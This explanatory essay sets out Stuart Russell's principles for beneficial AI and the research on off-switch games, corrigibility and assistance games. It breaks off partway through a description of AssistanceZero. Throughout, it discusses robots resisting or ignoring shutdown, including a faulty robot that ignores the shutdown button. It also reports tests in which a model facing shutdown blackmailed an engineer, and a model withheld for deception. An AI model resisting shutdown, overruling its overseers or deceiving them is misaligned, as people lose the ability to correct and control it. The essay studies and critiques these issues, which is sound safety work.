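# Stuart Russell's three principles for beneficial machines and what they leave out

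## The three principles and the problem they answer

Stuart Russell's three principles for beneficial machines are a proposal for designing artificial intelligence (AI) that people can still control when it becomes very capable. Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, where he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016. He and Peter Norvig wrote the widely used textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Russell set out the principles in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers. The central idea is that a machine should try to bring about what people prefer without assuming it already knows what that is.

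### The standard model

Russell proposed the principles to replace what he calls the standard model, in which people choose an objective, put it into a machine, and leave the machine to find the actions that best achieve it. He traces the idea to Aristotle in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a chapter in *Perspectives on Digital Humanism*. Aristotle thought that we deliberate about means and take the end as given. The founders of AI in the 1940s and 1950s drew on this tradition when they defined an agent as intelligent to the extent that it picks actions likely to achieve its objectives. For example, an engineer gives a route planner a destination and a measure to minimize, such as travel time, and the program finds the route with the lowest total. Similarly, a reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward that its designer has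 defined. Economists, statisticians and control theorists follow the same pattern.

Problems arise when a capable machine pursues an incomplete objective. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and everything did, including his food and his family. In the slides for his 2017 talk *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell puts Midas next to a 1960 warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

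Leaving something out of an objective can do active harm because an optimizer compares its options only by the measure it has. Suppose Harriet owns a household robot whose single objective is to bring her coffee as fast as possible. If knocking over the baby's cot saves a second, the robot knocks it over, because its objective measures only time. A more capable robot finds more such trades. It also has a reason to resist anyone who tries to stop it, since, as Russell puts it in the slides, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot with almost any fixed objective does better by staying switched on and acquiring resources, even if nobody has programmed it to fear death.

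Milder versions of this problem already happen. In a January 2020 Quanta Magazine article, the Stanford roboticist Dorsa Sadigh said that people asked what they want from a self-driving car would answer "collision avoidance". But cars that put safety above everything drive too slowly and brake so often that passengers feel sick, and Sadigh had often sat behind one in San Francisco that had stopped for something like a plastic bag. An engineer can fix this by adding another term to the objective, provided somebody notices the omission in time and can still intervene. Russell expects people to lose both abilities as machines improve.

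In *TI pioneer*, an interview that Estonia's public broadcaster ERR ran in November 2026, Russell admitted that he had missed the problem when he wrote the first edition of the textbook in 1994. In that edition's framework, an agent was supposed to maximize some measure of performance. Russell now thinks no single measure can include everything that matters.

Some reviewers of *Human Compatible* doubted that an intelligent machine would carry out its objective as literally as Midas's wish was granted. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that general intelligence could not exist without common sense and social judgment, and that these would temper what the machine did. She is partly right. Today's language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing, seem to know a good deal about what people care about. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) quotes the researcher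 Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks such training yields a system that "understands human values fairly innately now". But knowing what Harriet values does not give a machine any reason to act on it. In the standard model, the robot uses everything it knows, including about Harriet, to pursue its objective, so it could predict that she will be furious about the cot and still go ahead.

### What the principles are

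In *Human Compatible* Russell states them as follows:

1. On what the machine is for: "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences."
2. On what it knows at the start: "The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are."
3. On where it can learn more: "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior."

The three principles are advice to the people who build machines. A developer who follows them tries to build a system that they describe accurately. Russell says in the book that he does not mean developers to write them into the software as rules, which is one difference from the three laws of robotics that Isaac Asimov invented for his fiction in 1942. Russell has also described the second principle as more a statement of fact than a principle, since machines will in practice not know exactly what people want,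 and he advises developers to design for that uncertainty.

The wording took some years to settle. Russell told Quanta Magazine that the idea came to him in 2014 on the Paris metro, while he was listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* to learn a choir part. It struck him that "the aggregate quality of human experience" was what mattered, and therefore what AI was for. He didn't see how a machine could know what that was until a few months later, when a conversation with the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought him back to his earlier work on inferring goals from actions. By the following spring, Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) described his aim as keeping machines "aligned with human values". The 2017 slides still say that the robot's objective is to realize "human values" and that human behaviour is "the best source" of information about them. In the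 slides for Russell's 2019 talk of the same title, *Provably Beneficial AI*, "values" has become "preferences" and "the best source" has become "the source", with an asterisk after "behavior", while the book has "the ultimate source".

These edits change the proposal somewhat. The quality of a person's experience is a matter of what happens in that person's mind, while a preference can be about anything, including what happens after the person's death. Russell dropped "values" because readers took it to mean moral values. Changing "best" to "ultimate" also makes the claim stronger, because the best source is one source among several, whereas the ultimate source is where all the other evidence comes from in the end. Russell can make the stronger claim because he counts any choice between options as behaviour, including a complaint, a vote or a letter to the editor.

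The first principle also rules out a machine that adopts human goals as its own, which Russell has lately come to worry about. If Harriet wants coffee, her robot should want Harriet to have coffee, not want coffee itself. At a conference in India in November 2026, he said that around 2020 the field had changed course and "started just imitating human beings", according to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*. The people who wrote the training text want to be rich, stay alive and gain power, and he expects systems trained on it to end up with the same objectives. As evidence he cited tests in which a system that expected to be shut down went through the responsible engineer's email, found something discreditable and blackmailed him. Experimenters set up those situations on purpose, so the tests show that the behaviour can occur but give little indication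 of how often it would.

### Preferences, priors and assistance games

Russell uses "preferences" in a technical sense, to mean a person's ranking of whole possible futures. In the book's words, "they cover everything you might care about, arbitrarily far into the future". Harriet's taste in coffee is a tiny part of her preferences, which also include her baby's sleep, her cat, her country and the state of the oceans in two hundred years, to the extent that she cares about them.

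A utility is a number that represents how strongly someone prefers an outcome, and an expected utility is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Harriet asks her robot for coffee while the baby is asleep. The robot can grind fresh beans, which is loud, or make instant coffee. It considers two hypotheses about her preferences. In the first, she cares mostly about the coffee, and fresh coffee has a utility of 10. In the second, she cares mostly about quiet, and running the grinder has a utility of −20. Instant coffee has a utility of 4 in both cases.

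The robot also needs a prior, the probabilities it assigns to possible preferences before it sees any evidence. Say it assigns 70 percent to the first hypothesis and 30 percent to the second. Grinding then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1, compared with 4 for instant coffee, so the robot makes instant. A robot that took the most likely hypothesis as its fixed objective would have used the grinder, despite a 30 percent chance that Harriet cared mostly about quiet.

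Russell's uncertainty also includes the possibility of learning more about the objective. He notes in the chapter that if the robot could never learn anything more about Harriet, it would behave exactly like a standard-model machine whose fixed objective was the average of the two hypotheses. The equivalence fails, he adds, as soon as further evidence about the objective may arrive. Suppose the robot can ask Harriet first, that asking loses no utility, and that she answers truthfully. Then 70 percent of the time it grinds for a utility of 10, and 30 percent of the time it makes instant for 4, for an expected utility of 8.2. That is more than twice the expected utility of acting on the best available guess. A machine with a fixed objective would gain nothing by asking, because it would have nothing left to learn about its objective.

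The robot can also get evidence about Harriet's preferences without asking her. Suppose that the next morning she grinds beans herself next to the cot, and that she would do this nine times in ten if she cared mostly about coffee and one time in ten if she cared mostly about quiet. By Bayes's rule, the probability that she cares mostly about coffee rises to 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.03), or about 95 percent. Grinding now has an expected utility of about 8.6, so the robot may use the grinder.

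This kind of updating can never raise a probability that starts at zero. If the robot's designers had left out the hypothesis that Harriet minds the noise, the robot could not have learned it from any amount of shushing. So Russell asks in the book that the machine give at least a small probability to every logically possible preference. This condition is demanding, but it matters because the proof he reports in the chapter, that a robot of this kind never leaves the human worse off on average, assumes a suitable prior.

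Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what someone wants from what they do. Russell proposed it in 1998 and developed it with the computer scientist Andrew Ng. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward, while the inverse method looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Quanta Magazine describes a two-armed robot in Scott Niekum's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin that watched a person set a table. After seeing one fork placed to the left of one plate, the robot could not tell whether forks belong to the left of plates or on that particular spot of the table, but a few more demonstrations resolved the ambiguity.

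Plain inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if no machine were watching. An assistance game drops that assumption. In this model, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their colleagues first called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a human and a machine share one payoff that only the human knows at the start. The human can act in order to teach the machine, and the machine can ask questions. Economists study a similar problem in how an employer gets good work out of an employee, except that the robot has no interests of its own and so needs no incentives.

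A toy case from the 2019 slides shows how much difference teaching makes. A person values paperclips at 49 cents each and staples at 51 cents, and the robot knows only that the two values add up to a dollar. The person moves first and can make two staples ($1.02), two paperclips ($0.98) or one of each ($1.00). The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. If the person makes two staples, which are worth the most on the first move, the robot concludes that the person prefers staples and makes 90 more, for a total of $46.92. If the person makes one of each, the robot takes this as a sign of near-indifference and makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00. The person therefore does best by giving up two cents on the first move to show the robot that the two values are close. A robot that assumed people always choose the action with the highest immediate value would misunderstand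 this choice.

In the same slides, Russell returns to the coffee example to argue that a robot this unsure of itself can still act. When Harriet asks for coffee, the robot learns that she values it more than the robot had supposed, other things being equal. It does not need to know how she feels about the curtains so long as it leaves them alone. Leaving things alone is usually safe, he argues, because people's efforts have largely shaped the world, so its present state carries information about what they want. This seems right for Harriet's kitchen but is less convincing where things are as they are because somebody was poor or had no say.

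### "Whose values?"

People most often ask Russell whose values he intends to put into the machine. Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema Magazine, raised a version of this question when he wrote that no single conception of the good life suits all peoples and all times. Russell replied that nobody he knew of in the field believed in one universal set of values that engineers would install, and Gardels printed the exchange in *Human-Compatible AI*. Russell cited a passage in *Human Compatible* that calls this idea the most common misunderstanding of his proposal. He writes there that "putting in values" is the mistake he wants to avoid, because values are so hard to get right and getting them wrong could be catastrophic. He uses "value" as economists do, to mean how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise".

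Russell proposes that the machine learn to predict which life each person would prefer, while treating its predictions as uncertain and incomplete. There could be billions of these predictive models, one for each person on Earth. He thinks this is feasible because Facebook already kept more than two billion individual profiles when he wrote the book. But that shows only that a company can store that many profiles, and a profile that predicts clicks is very different from one that predicts which life someone would want.

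This mostly answers the charge that Russell is imposing his own values, since Harriet's robot would learn her preferences rather than his opinions. The answer is less complete when an action affects several people who disagree. Russell accepts that anyone making the choice would then face tradeoffs, and suggests to Gardels that a machine might add up everyone's utilities. But he also says that if somebody's religion requires killing you, your right to life "trumps their deeply held religious belief every time". Adding up utilities would usually favour the victim, who loses so much, but it might not if there were enough believers with strong enough feelings. Putting the right to life first every time is a moral rule that Russell did not get from a predictive model of anyone.

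Russell would probably say that this matters less than it seems. He writes in the book that moral dilemmas exist because there are good arguments on both sides, and that a machine could resolve most of them wrongly without causing a catastrophe, whereas the survival of the human race is not a dilemma. This is a fair defence of his priorities, but it means that the principles aim first at avoiding disaster, and a machine could meet that aim and still treat some people badly.

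### What the principles can leave out

Philosophers who list what makes a life go well, such as health, friendship and knowledge, always face the complaint that something is missing. A machine built to promote such a list, however well meant, would repeat Midas's mistake because it would give no weight to anything the list left out. Russell's principles contain no such list. If Harriet cares about hedgehogs, hedgehogs already count, even if the machine's designers never thought of them.

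So it makes more sense to ask what the wording of the principles excludes than which good Russell forgot. Because the preferences must be "human", animals count only as far as some person cares about them. "Behavior" is poor evidence of what someone prefers if they cannot yet act or nobody sees their choices. "Maximize" requires a common scale as soon as there are two people, and "preferences" assumes that people should be given what they want. The designers can also introduce an omission through the machine's prior, if they assign zero probability to a preference that people in fact have.

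Russell names several of the gaps himself. The first open problem in his chapter is how a machine should decide when its actions affect more than one person. Under it he lists the preferences of evil individuals, which a machine told to realize human preferences would seemingly have to serve, and positional goods, such as the biggest house in the street, which a machine cannot give to one person without taking them from another. He also lists the comparison of preferences between people. If all of Harriet's utilities were multiplied by ten, she would make exactly the same choices, so those choices cannot show whether her coffee matters more than her neighbour's sleep, however long the robot watches her.

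Russell also says that preferences change. This raises the philosophical problem of how to decide on behalf of someone who will want different things later, and the practical problem of how to make sure that a machine has no incentive to change people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. He calls all of these research problems. Some of them plainly are, but it is harder to see what research could establish whether an evil person's wishes should count.

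Russell has since become blunter about what machines can learn. In late September 2026, news broke that OpenAI was shelving a model it had meant to release as GPT-6.1 Astra. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reported that tests had shown the model to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said of the decision. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same interview, says he regrets the term "alignment", which he says he first used for machines' goals in 2014. He complained that people have come to think the only solution is a machine that matches us perfectly and knows exactly what we want, which he considers unattainable. He also rejected the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run by itself.

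Russell never promised a perfect match in the second principle, although the headlines made this sound like a retreat. If a machine could know exactly what people want, there would be no need to keep it uncertain. But his emphasis has shifted. In the book the machine is "initially" uncertain, which leaves open that it might one day finish learning. In the interview with ERR a month later, Russell described a machine that is never completely sure of its objective. He also added a rule, not found in the three principles, for what the machine should do when it lacks information. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) summarizes this rule as putting humanity's interests ahead of those of the individual user.

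## A robot that can be switched off

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to keep people away from its off switch, and Russell expects the second principle to remove that reason. If a robot is unsure what Harriet wants and she reaches for the switch, she probably knows something it doesn't. In *Human Compatible* he calls the off-switch problem "the core of the problem of control for intelligent systems", because people who can switch a machine off may be able to control it in other ways too. He and his colleagues also proved a version of the claim that uncertainty removes the machine's reason to protect its switch, so readers can check what the claim depends on.

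### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human, Harriet, and a robot that is considering one action, such as booking her an expensive hotel. The robot can act at once and bypass her, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can defer to Harriet by telling her what it intends to do and waiting for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

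Let U be Harriet's utility from the booking, where no booking has utility 0. Harriet knows U, but the robot has only a prior over it. The robot's payoff is the same as Harriet's, so acting is worth E[U], the expected value of U, and switching off is worth 0. If Harriet is rational, she lets the robot go ahead when U is zero or more and stops it when U is negative. She then gets the larger of U and 0, so deferring to her is worth E[max(U, 0)].

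Whatever the value of U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. Its average is therefore at least as large as both E[U] and 0, so the robot never does worse on average by deferring. It does strictly better if it gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) uses the numerical example from Russell's book. The robot thinks U, the value of a hotel booking to Harriet, is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and +60. Acting is worth the midpoint, 10. If the robot defers, there is a 60 percent chance that Harriet approves, and the hotels she approves are worth 30 on average, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

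The difference of 8 is the value of asking, and it comes from the 40 percent of cases in which Harriet prevents a loss that averages 20. The robot should therefore ask unless the interruption would harm Harriet by more than 8. If the harm is 3, asking still yields 15 and the robot should ask. If she is in surgery and the harm would be 12, the robot should book the hotel.

All of this depends on Harriet pressing the switch for a reason. Suppose instead that lightning sometimes trips the switch, regardless of whether the hotel is any good. If the robot waits for the lightning, it gets either U or 0 at random, and it can do at least as well by choosing whichever it estimates is better. If the robot believed that Harriet's decisions were just as unrelated to the hotel's quality, it would have no reason to leave her the switch.

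### When Harriet makes mistakes

Suppose Harriet gives the wrong answer with probability p, whatever U is. When she is right, deferring is worth 18 as before. When she is wrong, she turns down the good hotels, which yields 0, and approves the bad ones, which contribute 0.4 × (−20) = −8. On average, deferring is worth 18(1 − p) − 8p, or 18 − 26p. Acting is still worth 10, so deferring is worse than acting once p exceeds 8/26, or about 0.31.

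A flat error rate understates Harriet's judgment a little, since people mostly get close calls wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use a "noisily rational" human, who lets the robot go ahead with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where U is the value of the action to her and a larger β means worse judgment. With β at 10, Harriet approves a hotel worth −5 to her 38 percent of the time, but one worth −40 less than 2 percent of the time. She is wrong in about 14 percent of cases overall, and deferring to her is worth about 16.5, compared with 14.4 under a flat error rate of 14 percent.

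For a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive a general formula for the incentive to defer:

Δ = σ² × (how sharply Harriet's approval rises with U) − |μ| × (the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess)

The robot defers when Δ is positive. Uncertainty and a human who responds to what is at stake both make the first term larger, while a confident estimate makes the second term larger. "The Off-Switch Game" accepts that Δ should sometimes be negative, so that the robot does not defer. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool has little uncertainty about what it should do, and it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

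Finally, suppose the robot becomes certain that U is 10. Acting is worth 10, and deferring to Harriet is worth 10(1 − p), where p is the probability that she errs. So the robot gains nothing by waiting if she never errs, and loses by waiting if she might. The table shows how quickly a robot's tolerance for human error shrinks as it becomes more confident, assuming every value in the range is equally likely.

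| Robot's belief about U | Acting | Deferring to a human who never errs | Error rate above which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 30 | 10 | 11.25 | 10% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| exactly 10 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress, their proof holds even for a robot that is highly confident the action is good. But a robot that is 90 percent sure Harriet will like the hotel gains only half a point by asking a perfect judge, and it would lose that gain if the judge made two mistakes in a hundred.

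Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. In simulations with an unknown customer, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty made it defer more and achieve less, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to other beliefs and kinds of irrationality and described the same trade-off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, with a human of limited rationality, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it has some uncertainty. This is only a necessary condition, and the paper leaves open how to choose a prior that favours deferring.

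### What happens when the robot has learned enough

A robot that follows the third principle keeps learning, so it becomes less uncertain. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), which Russell co-wrote, studies how this affects obedience. In its model, a human gives the robot an order at every step and the robot decides whether to follow it. The paper proves that the ideal robot follows every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. When the simulated human made mistakes, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for her.

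They count this in the robot's favour, since a robot that always obeyed could never do better than the person giving the orders. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, see it as a flaw in the whole approach and call it the problem of fully updated deference. The robot defers to Harriet to learn from her, so once it has learned what she can teach it, it has no further reason to defer.

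This can happen in a single exchange in the hotel example. Suppose Harriet errs 10 percent of the time and says no to the robot that puts U between −10 and 90. Her answer is equally likely to be a mistake about a good hotel (0.9 × 0.1) or a correct verdict on a bad one (0.1 × 0.9). Good hotels are worth 45 on average and bad ones −5, so the robot still expects the booking to be worth +20. It books the hotel even though it has given her answer the weight it deserves on its assumptions.

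Scott Alexander (2022), in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, illustrates the argument with a joke about an AI that wants to tile the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is, so in a sense it satisfies the second principle, but people's protests can teach it only about colours. A robot that is uncertain about Harriet's preferences may likewise be uncertain about the wrong part of them.

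Some defenders of assistance games accept the conclusion but deny that it is a problem. They say that if the robot knows better than Harriet, it should overrule her, as good parents overrule a toddler. This argument holds if the robot's model of her is right, but it offers little reassurance to someone who wanted an off switch in case the model was wrong.

Russell's own position, that a machine should never be completely sure of its objective, gives a better reply. People's preferences cover whole futures, so a robot that has watched Harriet for years will still meet situations in which it learns something new about hers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that even a robot that knew her preferences perfectly might not know some fact about the world that she knows, which would give it another reason to wait.

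How much this helps depends on what the robot is still uncertain about. If it has only a little doubt about whether Harriet will like the hotel, it will ignore her if she is at all unreliable, as the table shows. But suppose it is 99.5 percent sure that an action is worth 10 and sees a 0.5 percent chance of a disaster worth −1,000. Acting is then worth 4.95, and deferring to a perfect Harriet is worth 9.95. The robot should defer unless her error rate exceeds 33 percent, which is more than the very unsure robot in the first example would tolerate. So the reply works rather well for the cases that worry Russell most, provided the robot still takes the disaster seriously as a possibility, but its prior may never have included that possibility.

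### When the prior is wrong

The theorem in the off-switch game assumes that the robot's beliefs about U are sound. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what happens if a programmer has made a mistake. In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. There is a one in ten chance that the programmers got a sign wrong when describing the human's reward, in which case the robot calculates the −50 as +54.

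The faulty robot has the right prior about which case it is in, and it updates on the human's orders. Neither helps, because it values the risky action at more than 1 in both cases. It takes the action whatever she says, and 5 percent of the time she loses 50. These losses alone lower her average result by 2.5, and she can never gain more than 2, so she would be better off without the robot. Adding a shutdown button changes nothing, since the robot sees no reason to obey it. Carey points out that the earlier theorems don't apply here because they require the robot to have correct beliefs after seeing the evidence.

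He then tries several repairs. If the programmers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the human can order the safe action and then a shutdown, which earns 1 when the robot works and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot will avoid the state in which the button works if it can find a route around it. The programmers could offer a large reward for shutting down, but then a healthy robot shuts down too and does nothing useful. They could instead make the robot indifferent by setting the reward equal to what it expects to lose by shutting down. Small incentives then determine whether the button works. It works if the robot would lose slightly more reward than it gains by avoiding the button, but fails if the robot can salvage a useful part from it.

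Carey measures these repairs against the requirements that Nate Soares and colleagues at MIRI set out in 2015 for a "corrigible" system, one that lets people correct it. Such a system should have an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button, no incentive to prevent the press or to press the button itself, and an incentive to ensure that any machine it builds also obeys the button. Meeting all these requirements at once is hard for other systems too, not only for Russell's robots. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proves three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press, even when they must give something up to do so.

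Russell would fix a faulty prior by making it broad enough to rule nothing out. Simulations by Milli and colleagues, in which robots had the wrong list of features that people care about, support this approach. When the list was too short, the robot obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse for its owner than one that simply followed orders. Adding irrelevant features made the robot obey more than it needed to, but it eventually learned to do as well as possible.

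It is dangerous for a robot to consider too few hypotheses about what a person wants. Suppose a robot can set the heating to 15, 20 or 25 degrees, and its prior includes only two kinds of hypothesis: that Harriet always prefers a hotter room, or that she always prefers a colder one. She asks for 20. No hypothesis makes 20 the best setting, so the robot concludes that she made a mistake and picks 15 or 25. It would have understood her if its prior had included the possibility that she likes 20 degrees best.

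Milli and colleagues also propose a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing something. At first the robot simply obeys, while checking how often its method of inference would have led it to follow a first order. A robot with a sound model should nearly always follow one. If the robot often would not have, its model is probably incomplete, and it should keep obeying. In their simulations, this helped the robots with missing features and did not hurt the others.

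But Carey describes an error that would get past such checks. Suppose a bug makes the robot treat two actions as one and always perform the worse one. It watches the human repeatedly choose the better one, records this as the action it already knows, and concludes that it predicts her perfectly. If the better action is shutting down, the robot permanently ignores the shutdown command.

A broad prior can cover a hypothesis the designers left out, as long as the robot can compute with it. Carey doubts that it can, because reasoning about all possible worlds and all possible values is intractable, and the shortcuts engineers use instead can contain errors. A broad prior also doesn't correct a wrong sign or a confusion between actions, which are faults in how the robot interprets the evidence. Carey concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button" and recommends a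 small separate module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that can override the rest of the system. The robot would also need a small incentive to keep the module. He thinks such a design is feasible within an assistance game, but he doesn't provide one.

### When the robot and the human see different things

In the original game, Harriet knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell also co-wrote, drops this assumption but keeps her perfectly rational.

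In the main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and the payoffs from running the code are as follows.

| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
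| She has version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, her best policy is to say no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, because the old code now also runs on version 1.0, where it is worth 3 and she would have stopped it. The best assistant therefore bypasses a perfectly rational person half of the time.

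The obvious remedies can make this worse. The assistant can always defer if it sees nothing relevant that she doesn't see, but giving her more information can make it defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when she can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, it runs one kind of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but she has less control over the assistant.

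Communication has a similar effect. If the assistant can tell her everything it has seen, there is an optimal policy in which it always defers to her. Where this is possible, it fully answers the objection. If the channel is limited, allowing one more message can change the assistant from always deferring to almost never deferring.

The person may have no reason to complain, since the payoffs are hers and she would presumably choose 7/4 over 1. But the file-deletion game is a counterexample to the claim that a helpful robot with a rational owner will always let her make the final decision. The danger is greater if Carey's problem is also present. A very capable machine would observe much that its owner doesn't, so it would act without asking her in exactly those cases where she couldn't tell that it was wrong about her preferences.

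### Whether asking is worth it

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem about the value of information, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. According to the theorem, an agent never expects to do worse by getting free information before making a decision. Neth shows that this holds only under several conditions. The agent must maximize expected utility and be certain that it will update its probabilities by Bayes's rule. The information must be free, and getting it must not change the agent's options or anyone's preferences, including Harriet's.

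A robot might well fail some of these conditions. People who care especially about the worst case sometimes turn down free information because it might mislead them, and they may want machines that share their caution. Bayesian updating is also so demanding to compute that real machines can at best approximate it. Neth argues that a sensible machine would allow for this, and that if it has any chance of updating wrongly, there is some situation in which it should turn down free information. A referee suggested that people could avoid building machines with unusual attitudes to risk. Neth grants that this is reasonable but considers it a real drawback, and it wouldn't help with the updating problem. He also notes that nothing in the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to a rule for maximizing expected utility, so the theorem may not describe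 the systems people are building.

His other objection is that the robot may mishear Harriet, which is mathematically equivalent to Harriet making mistakes. Suppose she is never wrong, but the robot takes her yes for a no, or her no for a yes, 2 percent of the time. For the robot that puts U between −10 and 90, deferring is then worth about 39.7, while acting is worth 40.

A more recent proposal is meant to get more information from each signal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) considers a robot and a person building a small structure together from blocks. The person wants either shape A or shape B, and the robot doesn't know which. At one point, the only good move towards A is to place a block on the side, while for B, placing a block on the side or on top is equally good. The robot initially assigns A a 25 percent probability. The person wants A, so she places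 a block on the side.

A robot that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that she acts as if she were alone. She would certainly make this move if she wanted A, and half the time if she wanted B. The probability of A therefore rises to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.375), or 40 percent. The robot still assigns B the higher probability and builds it. It would also have built B if she had put the block on top. The paper shows that if such a robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of B, she cannot get it to build A, however rational it assumes she is.

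Their solution is for the robot to assume that she chooses her moves partly to be understood, like the person who gave up two cents to teach a robot about staples. If she had wanted B, she would have put the block on top to make that clear, so a block on the side means she wants A. They prove that in games where each goal has an unambiguous signal of this kind, one round of this reasoning is enough for the robot to learn the goal, whatever its initial belief.

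This method answers the objection that a robot with a lopsided prior can't be corrected, and it weakens Neth's point about weak signals. It doesn't answer Carey's objection, because the true goal has to be on the list and both players have to know the prior. If she wants a third shape that isn't on the list, the robot may become sure of the wrong one after a single move. The paper doesn't analyze moves that would make no sense under any goal on the list, but it says that a robot that saw one would typically lose confidence and do nothing. That would be a sensible safeguard, but it works only if no goal on the list would explain her protest. The method also doesn't help with fully updated deference, because it makes the robot certain of her goal as fast as possible, and the robot then has nothing more to learn from her.

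### What the second principle takes for granted

Uncertainty makes a robot defer only if its prior includes Harriet's true preferences and it can learn something new about them from her correction. Engineers can make both conditions more likely with broader priors, better channels for communication and a more realistic model of how people communicate. But whether the robot stops will still depend on its own estimate of how much her objection is worth.

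A defender of Russell could reply that Harriet's preferences include not being overruled by a machine, which most people dislike even when the machine is right. Suppose being overruled counts as −30 for Harriet. The robot that heard her no and still expected +20 from the hotel would now expect −10, and it would leave the booking alone. Russell doesn't need a new principle for this, since preferences, in his sense, cover everything a person cares about. This is a good reply for hotels, but the robot has to estimate the −30 as well, and a robot with a wrong sign in its code would count Harriet's annoyance as a benefit.

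If people want a switch that works even when the robot is badly mistaken about what they want, the robot has to obey it without first working out whether obeying is best. Harriet will then sometimes stop a robot that was right. The developers have to decide how much loss from these mistaken shutdowns is acceptable. They can't leave that decision to the robot's estimate of her preferences, because the switch is there in case that estimate is wrong.

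## A building assistant that infers its user's goal from behaviour

A robot needs some idea of what Harriet wants before it can weigh her objections sensibly, and under the third principle it has to get that idea from her behaviour. Earlier researchers had tried this in small assistance games with fewer than twenty possible goals. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues at Berkeley, including Russell, built an assistant for a game with about 10^400 possible goals.

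### The building game

The game is a simplified version of Minecraft, in which players build things out of cubes. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and each cell holds one of ten kinds of block, including air. A person and an assistant move around the grid and place or break blocks. Only the person can see the blueprint of the house, and the assistant gets no instructions, so it has to work out the design from what the person does.

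Both players share one score. An action that brings the building a step closer to the blueprint adds a point, and one that takes it a step further away subtracts a point. The blueprints come from houses that people built in an earlier study. The researchers held some back to test the assistant on unfamiliar houses.

Although there are 10^400 possible houses, their regularity helps the assistant guess which one the person wants. Someone who lays two sides of a rectangle, for example, will probably want the other two. Some jobs also require very little knowledge of the goal. Once the person has marked the outline of the foundation, the assistant can dig it out. The final decorations are much harder to guess.

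### How the assistant learns to help

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried a standard reinforcement learning method called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The assistant learned to do almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and lost it points. It had to learn both what the person wanted and how to act from one noisy score. After a lot of tuning, the best PPO assistant built about 7 percent of the house.

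As part of that tuning, the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by keeping the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go at a superhuman level by simulating possible continuations of the game. AlphaZero knows the rules and can tell who has won. The assistant doesn't know what the person will do next or which blocks are right, so a neural network has to estimate both:

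1. The network takes in everything that has happened so far and gives, for every cell, a probability for each kind of block in the finished house.
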